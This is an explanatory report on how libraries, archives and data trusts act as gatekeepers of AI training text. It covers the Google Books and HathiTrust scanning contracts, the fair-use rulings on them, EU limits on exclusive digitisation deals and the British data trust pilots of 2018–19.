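# Libraries, archives and data trusts as gatekeepers of AI training data

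## What it means for an institution to control access to training text

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from an enormous body of existing writing, called its training corpus. Most of this writing has come from the web, but libraries and archives hold a great deal that the web lacks, and AI developers have begun to ask for it. Rosalyn Metz's *The Ideological Storm* describes how Google invited Emory University to join its book-scanning project and Meta inquired about material in the university's special collections. Other developers scrape library websites without asking, and according to the Open Source Initiative's *A new paradigm for publishing library collections*, some do it so often that the libraries struggle to serve their ordinary patrons.

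A steward is an institution that holds a collection on behalf of others and decides what people may do with it. Gatekeeping means making access depend on who asks, for what purpose, or on what terms. A download speed limit that slows every visitor equally is not gatekeeping in this sense. A data trust is a legal structure in which independent trustees, rather than the company that wants the data, decide who may use it and why. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, ran pilots of data trusts. Most libraries are stewards but not data trusts, because they make decisions about their own holdings under their own mission and budget.

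### How a model learns from a corpus

Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with a number. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable values, called weights, which start out random. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) illustrates the next step with a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Given "There are few", the model estimates how probable each possible next token is. Austen's next word is "people", so the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make "people" more likely after those words. It does the same for every other token in the passage, and then for the next passage.

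This first stage, called pretraining, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It yields a base model with broad knowledge but no particular way of behaving. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour by training it further on selected examples and rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Library text is used mainly in pretraining, which needs far more data. Researchers disagree about how much of a finished model's character comes from pretraining. The U.S. Copyright Office cites one paper that credits pretraining with almost all of a model's knowledge, and another that calls this view an over-simplification at best.

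A trained model's weights mostly hold statistical patterns, though some passages survive word for word. One study that the U.S. Copyright Office cites found that a model had memorised at least one percent of its corpus. Either way, the model contains no file that a library could later ask to have back. In retrieval, the documents stay in a database, and the system looks up passages when a user asks something and gives them to the model to use in its answer. The model can cite the passages, and the library can later remove the documents from the database.

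People also measure a corpus in tokens, but the count depends on which model's tokenizer they use. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) counted the text of Harvard Library's Google Books scans with the tokenizers of five models and got totals between 248 billion and 311 billion. The lowest total works out at about 230,000 tokens a volume. Harvard released the public-domain part, which came to 242 billion tokens. Those million books would make up less than one percent of the more than 30 trillion tokens that Meta reported for its latest model at the time (The Star, *AI chatbots need more books*, 2025).

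### Why developers want books and archives

The U.S. Copyright Office reports that developers generally rate books highly as training text because they are edited, factually rich and wide in subject, though it notes that these ratings are partly subjective. It also cites Apple research that found that quality matters much more than quantity. Even a small number of books can supply much of the text in a corpus. In 2022 Google researchers trained a model on more than two billion documents, of which four million, or about one in five hundred, were books. Those books supplied roughly a fifth of the text.

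Long documents are valuable as training text because models need them to learn how distant passages relate, such as how a remark on page 10 bears on page 300. A model can use only the text that fits in its context window, but that window has grown from 512 tokens in an early system to millions in recent ones. Cargnelutti and colleagues found more than 629,000 Harvard volumes with over 100,000 tokens each, and suggest that the collection would suit training on long texts, though they had not yet tested this on a model.

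Libraries can also supply text in languages with little presence online. Greg Leppert, who runs the Harvard programme behind the release, told Harvard Law Today that Iceland's government had made material from its national libraries available for AI because it feared that models would not represent Icelandic language and culture. Harvard's scans contain text in 379 languages, but English, German and French account for three quarters of the tokens. Small languages each make up only a small share of the rest, though a few million tokens can make a difference for them.

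Archives add letters, records and manuscripts that exist nowhere else. The quantity of books is enough to explain the interest in them. *The Public Interest Corpus Releases Principles and Goals* (Price, 2025) cites an estimate that people have produced about 162 million books. HathiTrust, a shared repository of American research libraries, holds 19 million digitised volumes by Dan Cohen's count. If these matched the average length of Harvard's volumes, they would contain over four trillion tokens, a seventh of Meta's corpus, before removing duplicates and books still in copyright.

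The books that a library can provide with the least legal risk tend to be old, so for many purposes developers want them least. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) notes that the vast majority of books are not in the public domain and that developers want recent writing. At least 60 percent of the volumes in Harvard's dataset date from 1820 to 1920, and the dataset carries a warning about racism, sexism and colonial attitudes in the texts. Scanning errors also add noise to the text.

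### What a steward decides

A library that receives a request has more to settle than yes or no. Its decisions fall under five heads.

- What to digitise. Nobody can train on a book that nobody has scanned or typed out. Scanning is expensive and developers may offer to pay for it, which is why the *Statement of Shared Practice* (2026), a voluntary set of commitments that the University of Virginia's librarian coordinates, advises libraries to negotiate scanning money and training rights as separate agreements.
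- Who receives the files: the public, approved researchers, one company, or several. An exclusivity clause would stop the library from giving its scans to others, wholly or for some years.
- On what terms. The same statement asks institutions to sort requests into retrieval, fine-tuning (further training for a narrower job), general model training and evaluation, since each makes a different use of the text. Terms may also cover commercial use, payment, credit and passing copies on.
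- With what documentation. Provenance is the record of where an item came from and what people have done to it since. Harvard's release gives each volume's catalogue data, language and scan quality, and it lists probable duplicates without deleting them, so that users can judge for themselves.
- Whether permission can end. Withdrawing a document from a retrieval database is simple. General training is another matter, and the statement calls it "a disposition decision, not an access decision". Disposition is the archivist's word for what finally becomes of an item, and the point of the phrase is that, with current methods, the library cannot get the text out of the weights again.

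Whether a library can revoke its consent to training constrains its other decisions. If it cannot, it has to put everything it wants from the developer in the agreement before handing over the files.

### Possession, contract and copyright

A library's power to make these decisions can come from three places, and arguments about gatekeeping often run them together.

Copyright is the form of control that outsiders tend to assume libraries have, but libraries seldom hold it. It usually belongs to authors and publishers, even when a library owns the physical copy. Copyright also expires. According to *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a dataset of openly usable text, books published before 1929 were in the public domain in the United States as of 2024. The cutoff moves forward a year each January. For newer books, the US doctrine of fair use allows some copying without permission, and two 2025 rulings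 extended it to AI training.

Contracts can bind both a library and its users. A library is bound by its agreements with donors, publishers and scanning partners. The national library of the Netherlands, for instance, puts in-copyright newspapers online under agreements that cover private use and research but not AI training. Steven Claeyssens, a curator there, described these agreements in a reply to Padilla's *Tech Company GLAM collection training requests* (2026), a mailing-list thread among people who work with digital collections. Claeyssens wrote that anyone may have the library's public-domain text, but that the library has signs that large commercial developers crawled the protected text anyway. A library can also make users accept conditions before they download. Dave Hansen, who directs a non-profit for authors, doubts in the Authors Alliance's *Library and Archives 101* (2026)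 that courts will enforce such website terms, and predicts that libraries will not find the money to pursue violators. Careful academics would then obey the terms while others ignored them.

Possession gives control without any need for a legal theory, because whoever has the only copy or scan of a text decides who sees it. This matters because library holdings overlap less than people suppose. *Understanding the Collective Collection*, from OCLC, the cooperative that runs the largest shared library catalogue, estimates that for any two large research libraries, only one of the pair holds eight in ten of the books in their combined collection. Other libraries may also hold those books, but Dempsey's *library collections viewed systemically* reported that only a third of catalogue records had more than five holdings.

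An institution that holds the only copy of a text can control access to it without owning any rights in it. Suppose a small-town printer issued a history of the county in 1871, and the only surviving copy is in a university library. No copyright protects the book, so anyone who had the text could reprint it, sell it or train a model on it without asking. But only the library has the text, so it can decline to scan the book, show it only in the reading room, post it online for everyone, or give a scan to one company under a contract that forbids sharing.

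The example also shows the limits of that control. If the company breaks its promise and passes the scan to a second company, the library can sue the first for breach of contract. But the second company signed nothing, and the library has no copyright to enforce against it. If the library posts the text openly with no conditions, it can no longer control who uses it. Control through possession is therefore strongest before the first release and mostly gone afterward. Even before release, it is not absolute, at least for public bodies. Hansen cites a Michigan appeals court that ordered a state university to release papers it held under embargo, because they counted as public records.

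People disagree about whether a library should use this power over public-domain works. *Common Corpus* (2025), another open dataset, places no limits on reuse once copyright has expired. At the launch of the Harvard programme, Jonathan Zittrain, the law professor who leads the library lab where it began, spoke of public-domain works that "have remained fenced" and of opening them to all. The programme's first release nonetheless required users to leave contact details and accept noncommercial terms, which rest only on possession and contract. Cargnelutti and colleagues defend these requirements as a way to build a community around the data.

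### Values, accountability and power

People who want libraries to govern training text expect three different benefits from it, and a case can deliver one without the others.

One expectation concerns values, meaning the moral, political and cultural leanings of a model's answers. Leppert writes that AI systems are "only as diverse as the data on which they're trained". For good evidence, researchers could train models that differ only in whether their text includes the steward's selection, then compare their answers to questions that reveal values. They would need to repeat the comparison after post-training, which could remove any difference. Finding no difference when the selection makes up a realistic share of the training text would count against the claim, and so would a shift towards the attitudes of 1880. Care in choosing the text is not itself evidence about the model. Training-data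 attribution, which estimates how much a document influenced an output, may help, but its results are approximate.

Accountability here means that someone outside the company can find out what went into a model, object to it, and get a response that has consequences for the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes transparency about training data as limited and inconsistent. A public record that ties a named model to a named collection is strong evidence of accountability, as is a case where a steward's refusal, audit or withdrawal changed what a developer did. A contract clause that nobody has invoked is weaker evidence, and a well-documented dataset is weaker still if developers don't have to disclose that they used it. Stewards can also be more or less accountable, and a library that signs a confidential agreement makes itself harder to check.

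Early arguments about how library control would affect power were hopeful. *Books are Big AI's Achilles' Heel* (Cohen and Hansen, 2024) proposed a library-managed collection open to universities, non-profits and small companies as well as large ones, with a consortium that could distinguish between these groups and treat them differently. Creative Commons, the licensing organisation, also thought large companies had a huge advantage in access to books. By 2026 Hansen was warning against sorting users in this way, arguing that a system of formal agreements and negotiated payments suits any organisation with a legal department but shuts out almost everyone else.

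One can test the predictions of both arguments by checking who received the text, whether they got it at the same time and on the same terms, and whether anyone outside the largest companies built something with it. The last check matters even for open releases. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so free text may most help the companies that can already afford the chips. If a library is reluctant to share a book, those companies can also buy and scan a copy, provided the book is common enough.

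## What libraries gained and gave up in Google Books and HathiTrust

Libraries first faced these decisions on a large scale in 2004, when Google wanted their books for a search engine. Late that year, Google announced agreements with five large research libraries to scan their books and index every word. Readers would see all of a public-domain book, but only a few lines around the search term in a book still in copyright. The project grew to more than 20 million books, according to Fortune (2025).

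Libraries joined because they could not afford to scan so much themselves. The University of Michigan alone offered seven million volumes. When the University of California was considering joining, the Los Angeles Times' *UC May Join Google's Library Project* gave estimates of up to $35 a book for scanning. At the top estimate, scanning Michigan's collection would cost about $245 million. California expected to spend $1 million to $5 million initially and to receive no payment from Google.

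In exchange for lending its books, a library got digital copies of them, with limits on how it could use those copies. The limits matter a great deal to anyone who wants a million books but hardly affect a reader who wants one.

### What Michigan signed in 2005

Google and the University of Michigan's *Cooperative Agreement* took effect in June 2005. It covered printed books and journals but not special collections, and it left Michigan free to let other companies scan the same books. Google paid for its own staff, the scanning equipment and transport, while Michigan paid for storage, network capacity and its own employees' time. Google also promised to defend Michigan against copyright claims over the scanning, but not over Michigan's later use of the files.

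Five clauses determined who could do what with the scans.

- Section 2.5 gave Michigan the page images, the text that software had extracted from them, and basic catalogue data, normally within weeks of scanning. This included books still in copyright.
- Section 4.5 gave Google ownership of its own copy, for use in its search services. Google could also give, license or sell copies of the public-domain books to anyone.
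- Section 4.4.1 let Michigan put its copy on its own website. But Michigan had to block automated access and make reasonable efforts to stop people from taking scans for commercial purposes, passing them on or downloading them systematically.
- Section 4.4.2 let Michigan run joint services with other research libraries, provided that each of them accepted limits at least as strict. Google could enforce those limits directly.
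- Section 8.2 kept Michigan's obligations alive after the contract ended, "so long as Google or a successor continues to exist".

Michigan owned its scans, and having the files would normally have let it choose who received them, but its contract with Google took most of that choice away. If a company had asked in 2006 for all of Michigan's scans of nineteenth-century novels, the university would have had to refuse, even though the novels were not under copyright. Google could have sold the company the same scans.

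Google had to keep searching of the scanned books free for the public. If it failed to do so and did not fix the problem within thirty days of a complaint, Michigan would be released from its obligations under section 4.4.

### Stricter terms for later partners

Authors and publishers sued Google later in 2005, and at least one of the large contracts that followed was more cautious. The 2007 *Cooperative Agreement* between Google and the Committee on Institutional Cooperation covered twelve mostly Midwestern universities, which together promised at least 10 million volumes. The universities could download their public-domain scans within six months. Google kept their copies of in-copyright books in escrow, storing them on its own server until certain conditions allowed their release. These included the expiry of copyright and "well established case law" that libraries could lawfully hold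 such copies.

The universities could use their scans for teaching and research but could not share, license or sell any of them to an outsider without Google's written consent. These obligations continue indefinitely after the contract ends. But one clause let the universities put their public-domain scans in a shared repository, as long as the libraries that hosted it accepted the same limits.

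The 2007 contract also limited Google's use of in-copyright books to indexing the text, showing search results and displaying passages, and it permitted these uses only where copyright law did. These limits have become more interesting since Google started building language models.

Microsoft ran a smaller book-scanning programme in the same years. When it closed the programme in 2008, it released its library partners from their contractual restrictions. Google continued its programme and kept its restrictions on partner libraries.

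### The settlement that a judge rejected

In October 2008 Google and the authors and publishers who had sued it proposed a settlement. The Authors Guild's *Settlement Agreement* (2008) covered both lawsuits, and the parties filed an amended version in November 2009. Google would pay $125 million and could then sell access to out-of-print books still in copyright, sharing the revenue with the rights owners through a new registry. The lawsuit was a class action, in which a few plaintiffs represent everyone in the same position, so the deal would have bound nearly every owner of rights in a book published in the United States, except those who opted out.

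As a partner library, the University of California (2009) expected free full-text access to all its own digitised books and a large discount on a subscription to the rest. The same document listed questions from university staff, including what would happen if the subscription became unaffordable and whether only Google would have legal protection for orphan works, which are books still in copyright whose owners nobody can find.

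The settlement would also have created a research corpus from everything Google had scanned, then more than 10 million volumes. Up to two research centres would have held it for "non-consumptive" research, a term Google's representatives introduced for computer analysis that does not let anyone read the in-copyright books. Hagedorn, York and Levine (2009), in *Call for Proposal to Develop a HathiTrust Research Center*, listed the kinds of work the settlement named: improving page images, extracting information, studying how language changes, automated translation, and indexing. They also collected projects scholars wanted to try, such as tracing Plato's influence across countries and centuries and assembling a dictionary of an endangered language from scattered sources.

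Despite that list, their working group read the settlement as strict, concluding that in many cases, possibly all, staff would have to convert in-copyright text into a form people could not read before researchers received it.

Judge Denny Chin rejected the amended settlement in March 2011. He reasoned that the deal went far beyond the lawsuit, which concerned scanning and short excerpts, because it would have let Google sell whole books. Copyright normally requires a user to get permission first, but under the deal an owner who did nothing would lose control of the book. Google would also have had a near monopoly over unclaimed works, because no competitor could get the same release from owners who had never come forward. Chin thought that Congress, not private parties, should decide what to do about orphan works, and suggested that a deal covering only owners who opted in would meet many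 of the objections. Newman (2011) had described much the same problem in the subtitle of *The Google Books Settlement*, "A Private Contract in the Absence of Adequate Copyright Law".

The plan for a research corpus ended when the settlement failed. Libraries still had the scans Google had already given them, but they did not yet know whether they could lawfully run computational analysis on the ones still in copyright.

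### What the courts allowed

The federal appeals court in New York answered much of that question in two decisions. Both were based on fair use, which depends largely on whether a new use has a different purpose from the original and whether it takes sales from it.

Authors' groups sued the libraries over their shared collection of scans, and in *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014) the court held that copying whole books to build a searchable index was fair use. A search returned only page numbers and a count of matches, so it served a different purpose from the book and could not replace it. The court also allowed the libraries to give full text to readers whose disabilities prevent them from using print. It did not decide whether the libraries could make replacement copies of lost books, because the plaintiffs had not shown that this threatened any of their own works.

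*Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) was a harder case because Google had a profit motive and did show text from the books. The court still found fair use. Each excerpt was about an eighth of a page, and Google permanently blocked parts of every book so that nobody could piece together a usable substitute. The court also approved the exchange at the centre of the library contracts. Google could give each library digital copies of the books that library had lent, because the library had agreed to use them lawfully. In 2016 the Supreme Court let the ruling stand.

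The Authors Alliance's *The Public Interest Corpus* treats the Google Books and HathiTrust decisions as the foundation for computational research on library books. The 2025 rulings on AI training also built on them. But the judges in the two earlier cases considered uses that show readers facts about books or short passages from them, and had no reason to consider a program that writes new text.

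The rulings protected libraries against authors' copyright claims but did not release them from their promises to Google, because fair use is not a defence to breach of contract. Google's limits apply even to public-domain books, which can be copied without a fair use defence.

### Pooling the copies

The universities in the 2007 contract and the University of California, which had signed with Google in August 2006, founded HathiTrust in 2008 as a not-for-profit collaboration of academic libraries. Each university had a partial set of scans and a duty to preserve them indefinitely. Pooling the scans let them share storage costs and give readers one place to search.

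The University of Michigan runs HathiTrust on behalf of more than 200 member libraries. Members pay annual dues based partly on the size of their print collections, vote on the budget and elect representatives to a Board of Governors. Google has no seat on the board, and authors and readers have no representatives of their own, so the board answers to libraries.

A rights database records the copyright status of every volume and the reason for it. When a reader opens a book, the website checks this record and shows either the pages or only search results. Software assigns an initial status based on the date and place of publication in the catalogue, and trained reviewers then check the doubtful cases. Many involve American books published before 1964, whose owners had to renew the copyright after 28 years and often did not. HathiTrust's *Public Domain Champions* (2025) reports that reviewers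 opened 27,000 items to readers in 2024 and found 5,700 others still in copyright. They recorded when protection would end for those 5,700 so that HathiTrust can open them then.

This work takes time and skill, and a company in a hurry might skip it. It makes the collection more useful to anyone who needs to know which books are free to use, but Google's limits still apply because they depend on who made the scan.

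HathiTrust went ahead with a research centre after the settlement failed, using its own collection instead of the planned corpus. Indiana University and the University of Illinois set up the centre in 2011. It developed two main ways for scholars to analyse books by computer when they are not allowed to read them.

One was for the centre to release, instead of each page's text, a list of the words on it and how often each occurred. A page containing only the sentence "the dog chased the cat" would yield "the" twice and the other words once. Scholars can use these lists to follow a topic through two centuries of novels, but nobody can reconstruct the page from them.

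The other was the data capsule, a virtual computer that switched between two modes. In maintenance mode, a researcher could go online and install software but could not reach the books. In secure mode, the software could read the books, but the machine had no internet connection. Staff checked the results before releasing them.

Neither method is well suited to training a language model. Counts discard word order, which a model learns by predicting the next token. A capsule keeps the order, and a researcher could in principle train a small model inside one. But trained weights can contain memorised passages, and staff cannot check billions of numbers for hidden text as they can check a table of results. HathiTrust won a $5 million grant in 2026 for its planned AI services (NISO's *HathiTrust Awarded $5 Million Grant to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026)), which will have to build on a centre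 designed for scholars who study books.

### Europe's time limit and the Dutch contract

European libraries that joined from about 2010 offered Google only public-domain books, so they avoided the copyright dispute. Their contracts also had an end date, unlike Michigan's.

The national library of the Netherlands signed a contract with Google on 14 July 2010 covering 160,000 books. According to Price (2011), *National Library of the Netherlands Makes Its Contract With Google Available Online*, the library published the contract after a freedom of information request had led to the release of the British Library's. Arends, de Bont and Rosenberg (2024) compared the two contracts in *Demonopolizing the European Public Domain*. Under both, the library owns its copies and may let individuals use them for non-commercial research. It may also pass copies to universities, libraries and some public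 bodies if Google agrees and the recipient signs a separate agreement. Any commercial use needs Google's written permission. The restrictions on each copy last fifteen years from the day Google makes it available.

EU law sets a shorter norm. Under Article 12(3) of the 2019 Open Data Directive, exclusive rights from the digitisation of cultural material "shall in general not exceed 10 years". If a contract runs longer, it must be reviewed in the eleventh year and every seven years after that. The directive accepts that companies need time to recover their investment, but it also states the principle that public-domain works should stay in the public domain once digitised. An earlier EU report had suggested a maximum of seven years, according to the Open Rights Group's *Access to the Agreement between Google Books and the British Library*.

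The contract restricts each scan for fifteen years from the date Google delivered it. If Google delivered a Dutch book in 2013, the library could not give the scan to an AI company before 2028 without Google's permission. A firm ten-year limit would have ended that restriction in 2023. Arends and colleagues suggest in one passage that all the restrictions end by 2025, fifteen years after the signing, but scans delivered after the signing stay restricted for longer.

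They conclude that the review duty applies to these existing contracts. But the directive doesn't specify who should carry out the review or what would count as failing it. *How could the Digital Omnibus save Public Domain books from exclusive arrangements?* (2026), by COMMUNIA, which campaigns for the public domain, reports no evidence that anyone has reviewed one of the Google agreements. It adds that almost all the contracts remain secret and that a few early partners accepted limits that never expire. COMMUNIA estimates that a strict ten-year limit would release at least two million books.

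In interviews with Arends and colleagues, librarians who had worked with Google objected to the word "exclusivity" for limits that let the library use the scans too. They were grateful to Google, could not have paid for the work themselves and had never heard from another company willing to do it. A former Google employee pointed out that the contracts let libraries have other companies scan their books. Requests for commercial use were rare. Google told critics that anyone who wanted the whole collection for business could wait fifteen years or scan the books again.

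That answer was stronger when few businesses wanted the text. By July 2026 the Dutch library was itself co-sponsoring a plan to pool European scans for AI developers. The study it commissioned, Open Future's *European Books Data Commons* (2026), names Google's time limits as the main obstacle. It estimates that Google has scanned about 4.5 million volumes from European libraries, of which only 0.5 to 1.5 million are free of restrictions so far.

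The study also shows that the libraries' copies have gained value. Good software can now extract text from page images for about €0.002 a page, or 60 cents for a 300-page book. A library that has kept the images can therefore replace poor text from 2010 with a better version without Google's help. Scanning the paper again would cost far more.

Based on continuing talks rather than a signed agreement, Open Future expects Google to offer every European partner new terms that cut the limit to ten years, counted from when the library received each copy. Meanwhile, according to COMMUNIA's *Draft Digital Omnibus report* (2026), a draft in the European Parliament that June would make the ten-year norm a binding rule, with a five-year limit for the very largest platform companies, including Google's parent. It would still allow renewals in the public interest. The timing suggests, but cannot prove,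 that the prospect of a binding rule helped the libraries' case more than seven years of a general norm had.

### Which limits still bind in 2026

The position of American libraries is harder to establish because Google and the University of Michigan rewrote their contract in May 2009 in expectation of the settlement. The new contract let Michigan give public-domain scans to other institutions for non-commercial scholarship and, from May 2029, to almost anyone who did not compete with Google's search and hosting services. All limits on public-domain works would end on 1 January 2050, and in 2024 the two sides would consider ending them earlier.

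But the amendment would become void if the settlement failed and both sides agreed that it had no prospect of taking effect. They would then sign a new amendment containing a list of specified clauses. The clause with the dates 2024, 2029 and 2050 is not on the list, although a listed clause refers to it. These documents alone do not show whether the dates apply today or whether the 2024 review took place.

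Some of the new arrangement survived in later paperwork. An institution must sign Google's *Distribution Agreement for Non-Profit Uses* (2019) before it can receive public-domain scans from Michigan. According to the agreement, Google's contract with Michigan requires this step. Under the 2005 contract, a partner library would have signed with Michigan instead. The institution promises to use the scans only for research, scholarly or academic purposes and to make reasonable efforts to prevent bulk downloading. It also promises not to pass the scans on or run a commercial service that competes with Google's.

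Penn Libraries told researchers at the University of Pennsylvania that the university's agreement with Google had increased the number of volumes they could analyze computationally from about 800,000 to 6.6 million. The added volumes, nearly nine in ten of the new total, were all in the public domain or openly licensed, but the researchers could not use them this way until Google agreed.

The form does not mention AI. A university laboratory could plausibly train a model on the scans for research, but it could not give the scans to a company or publish them as a dataset. The form does not address whether the laboratory could release the finished model, a question that was not foreseen when the form was written.

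So in 2026 Michigan and the universities covered by the 2007 contract still cannot supply their Google scans to an AI developer on their own authority, even for books that are centuries old. Copyright law also applies to scans of books still in copyright. The Authors Alliance, which wants libraries to build a shared corpus for researchers, writes that Google Books terms have sometimes constrained library services "more than necessary". It lists old scanning contracts among the legal issues that libraries would have to handle carefully in building such a corpus.

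Google can waive its limits when it wants to. Fortune reports that the company worked with Harvard to clear the university's public-domain scans for release in 2025. Harvard decided to share the scans, but it needed Google's cooperation to do so.

### Google's own use of the scans

No library contract stops Google from keeping its copies, and the company has very wide rights to use those of public-domain books. According to the Open Rights Group, Google used public-domain books early on for text mining, search and translation software, and this was the main commercial purpose of the scanning. Translation software of that period was trained on large bodies of text, so Google was using library books to improve a language product well before chatbots.

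It is less clear whether Google has trained its recent models on the scans. Arends and colleagues argue that it can, and that this gives it an advantage over every other developer, but they offer no evidence that it has. The librarians they interviewed doubted that the scans were ready for training without further work, though that work would be a small obstacle for a company with Google's engineers. Google's 2023 technical report on its first Gemini models listed books among the training data but did not give their source.

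For in-copyright books, the 2007 contract may matter more than copyright law. Even if a court might find that training is fair use, the contract limits Google to indexing, providing search results and displaying passages, and training a general model does not fit easily under any of these. The 2005 Michigan contract is less explicit, but it also permits use of the scans as part of Google's "Services", which it defines as search services. A university that suspected a breach could in theory sue, but it would first have to find out what Google had done. The 2005 contract gives Michigan no right to inspect how Google uses its copy.

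## Data trust pilots in Britain and what became of them

Authors and readers were not parties to the contracts between Google and its partner libraries. A data trust would add a third party, trustees with a legal duty to decide in someone else's interest. Organisations in Britain piloted the idea in 2018–19 and again from 2022, though none of the pilots involved library text.

The idea of data trusts entered British policy through a government-commissioned review in 2017 on how to grow the AI industry. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm that later advised on two of the pilots, the review recommended the trusts as a way to help organisations share the data they held with others that wanted to develop AI.

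### Two ideas with one name

In October 2018 the Open Data Institute first defined a data trust as "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data". Hardinges (2020), in *Data trusts in 2020*, compared it to a land trust, which looks after land on behalf of a local community. An organisation that holds data hands some control over it to trustees. The institute hoped this would allow more data to be used without alarming the people it concerned. In 2020 it added "fiduciary" to the definition. A fiduciary must put another party's interests first, as a lawyer must with a client.

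Sylvie Delacroix, a legal scholar, and Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist, were concerned instead that companies can assemble the small pieces of data people give away all day into a detailed picture of a person. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives individuals rights over their data, such as the right to ask a company to erase it. But using these rights takes time and knowledge, and one person's request has little effect on a large company.

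Delacroix and Lawrence proposed in *Bottom-up data Trusts* that people pool their rights under trustees who owe them "undivided loyalty". If 50,000 shoppers pooled their rights over a supermarket's loyalty-card records, for example, their trustees could bargain with the supermarket for all of them. The trustees might agree to research on diet but object to sales to insurers. Delacroix and Lawrence wanted many such trusts with different policies, so that a shopper who disliked one could move to another.

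The Open Data Institute's model needs an organisation willing to hand over control of its data, while the bottom-up model needs a law that gives individuals rights worth pooling.

### The three pilots of 2018–19

The institute ran its pilots with government money from December 2018 to the end of March 2019. Its announcement was ambitiously titled *UK's first data trusts to tackle illegal wildlife trade and food waste*, but at this stage the institute aimed only to produce a blueprint and some recommendations. The pilots examined whether a trust would be useful, and nobody expected one to be running by April.

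**Illegal wildlife trade.** The partner was WILDLABS Tech Hub, which promotes technology for conservation. According to the OECD, the project consulted eighteen stakeholders, including border agencies, technology companies and scientists. They considered two ways of using data to train AI. In one, researchers and charities would share pictures of animals and animal products, along with shipping invoices, so that developers could build smartphone software to help border officers recognise illegal goods. The other would use pictures and sound from cameras and sensors in the wild to train software to raise real-time alerts.

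The proposed trust would have collected, checked and stored the border data and decided who received it. The Open Data Institute (2019) thought a trust could help here because the parties' interests conflicted. Academics had collected data for research, and developers wanted it for products. The case for a trust was weaker for the camera and sensor data. Bunting and Lansdell (2019), in *Designing decision making processes for data trusts*, reported that the immediate opportunity was for cloud companies to host open data for free, and that it was unclear whether a trust would add anything. When the pilot ended, WILDLABS was still looking for money to set up a trust.

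**Food waste.** The institute worked with WRAP, an anti-waste non-profit, on food manufacturers' and retailers' data about what they throw away. Companies define and measure waste differently, which makes it hard to track through a supply chain. The partners aimed to design a legal and governance structure that other countries could copy. But several schemes for sharing such data already existed in Britain, and the pilot could not show that a trust's benefits would outweigh its costs and risks. One participant thought a trust might make agreements easier to set up, but didn't know whether it would change the outcome. The Food Standards Agency's *Food Data Trust* (2021) later set out a legal and governance plan for a separate food-sector trust.

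**Public services in Greenwich.** The Greater London Authority and the borough of Greenwich were already installing sensors as part of a European smart-city programme. The pilot considered data on parking spaces for coaches and electric cars, and data from the shared heating system of a council-owned housing block. Involve, a public participation charity, was responsible for designing how the trust would make decisions. Burall, Lansdell and Prior reported in *Greater London Authority/Royal Borough of Greenwich data trust pilot* that the two uses were not developed enough for a specific design, so they produced a general one. Under this design, members of the public would help to set the trust's purpose and its criteria for access, and would then review its performance, perhaps every year.

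Their main finding was that nobody had made clear what problem the trust was supposed to solve. The work had concentrated on the sensors. They also held a workshop with fifteen Londoners, too few to represent the city. The participants wanted a trust to be "watertight and squeaky clean" and did not want a council or the government to run it. They worried more about the heating data than the parking data, because the heating data came from inside people's homes. Burall and colleagues warned that a trust that disappointed these expectations could leave people more suspicious than before.

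Bunting and Lansdell, who compared all three pilots, reported that each had to some extent risked putting technical development ahead of a clear purpose. They also found that many organisations that held data wanted to specify exactly what others could do with it. Nobody can predict every use, so trustees need some freedom to decide, but the more freedom they have, the more control each organisation gives up by joining.

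None of the pilots appears to have led to a working trust by 2020. That year Hardinges, who worked on the programme, gave a long answer to people who asked to see a real data trust. Hardinges included a maritime safety scheme with data from about 3,500 ships, but mentioned the three pilots only as the institute's first experiments. London has continued to share data through its Datastore, which the city authority runs itself. Wauben (2025), in *Local data sharing*, called the Datastore a really important tool for problems that no single organisation can solve.

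The institute had reported "huge demand" from organisations around the world to explore data trusts. This showed that they were curious, but giving up control of data, or paying someone else to look after it, is a much larger commitment than exploring the idea.

### Whether trust law fits data

In English law, the trustees of a trust hold property but must use it for the beneficiaries. The institute's lawyers concluded that this was the wrong legal form for a data trust. Mills & Reeve's *Structure of a data trust* summarises their report, which set out five possible structures. One objection was that the law does not recognise data as property, so there is nothing for trustees to hold. Another was that ordinary trustees must act in the best interests of the beneficiaries, whereas the pilots needed trustees who could balance the interests of data holders, data users and the public.

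Other lawyers disagreed about property. Ben McFarlane, a law professor, argued in October 2019 that trustees could hold people's rights over data even if they could not hold the data. A post on a University of Oxford law blog compared this to a bank account, which one person can hold on trust for another even though the account is only a claim against the bank and not ownership of any particular assets in it. So a court ruling that data is not property for one purpose, such as suing someone who interferes with it, does not settle whether a trustee can hold it. Delacroix and Lawrence made a similar argument about GDPR rights.

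The term "data trust" still has no agreed meaning. The Open Data Institute says that data trusts "are not legal trusts", but the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021) treats them as based on UK trust law and discusses co-operatives, companies and contracts as alternatives.

Hardinges thought the dispute mattered less than it seemed, because a company or charity can also impose strict duties on the people who run it. The National Trust, which cares for historic land and buildings, began in 1894 as a not-for-profit company. UK Biobank, which has looked after genetic data and samples from about half a million people since 2006, is a charitable company whose directors are also charity trustees. It is better evidence than any of the pilots that independent stewardship of data can last, though it was set up to build a new collection and did not have to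 persuade existing holders to give up theirs.

### Who pays for a trust

Burall and colleagues roughly estimated what a trust would spend on consulting the public and other interested parties. Consultation during setup would cost £120,000 to £220,000 over six to twelve months. Once the trust was running, consultation would cost £20,000 to £70,000 a year, plus £5,000 to £20,000 for each exceptional decision. The total for setup and the first five years of operation would be £220,000 to £570,000, excluding exceptional decisions. A trust would also have to pay for staff, lawyers and computers.

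Each possible source of money has a drawback. A trust could charge for access, but then it would have a financial reason to approve requests. The Londoners at the workshop accepted that others might profit from data, but not that a trust should release it only to raise revenue. A trust could sell analysis of the data, though Hardinges warned that this might crowd out other organisations that could do useful work with it. Organisations that contribute data might pay if sharing it served their own aims, but they would then be funding a body that is supposed to be independent of them.

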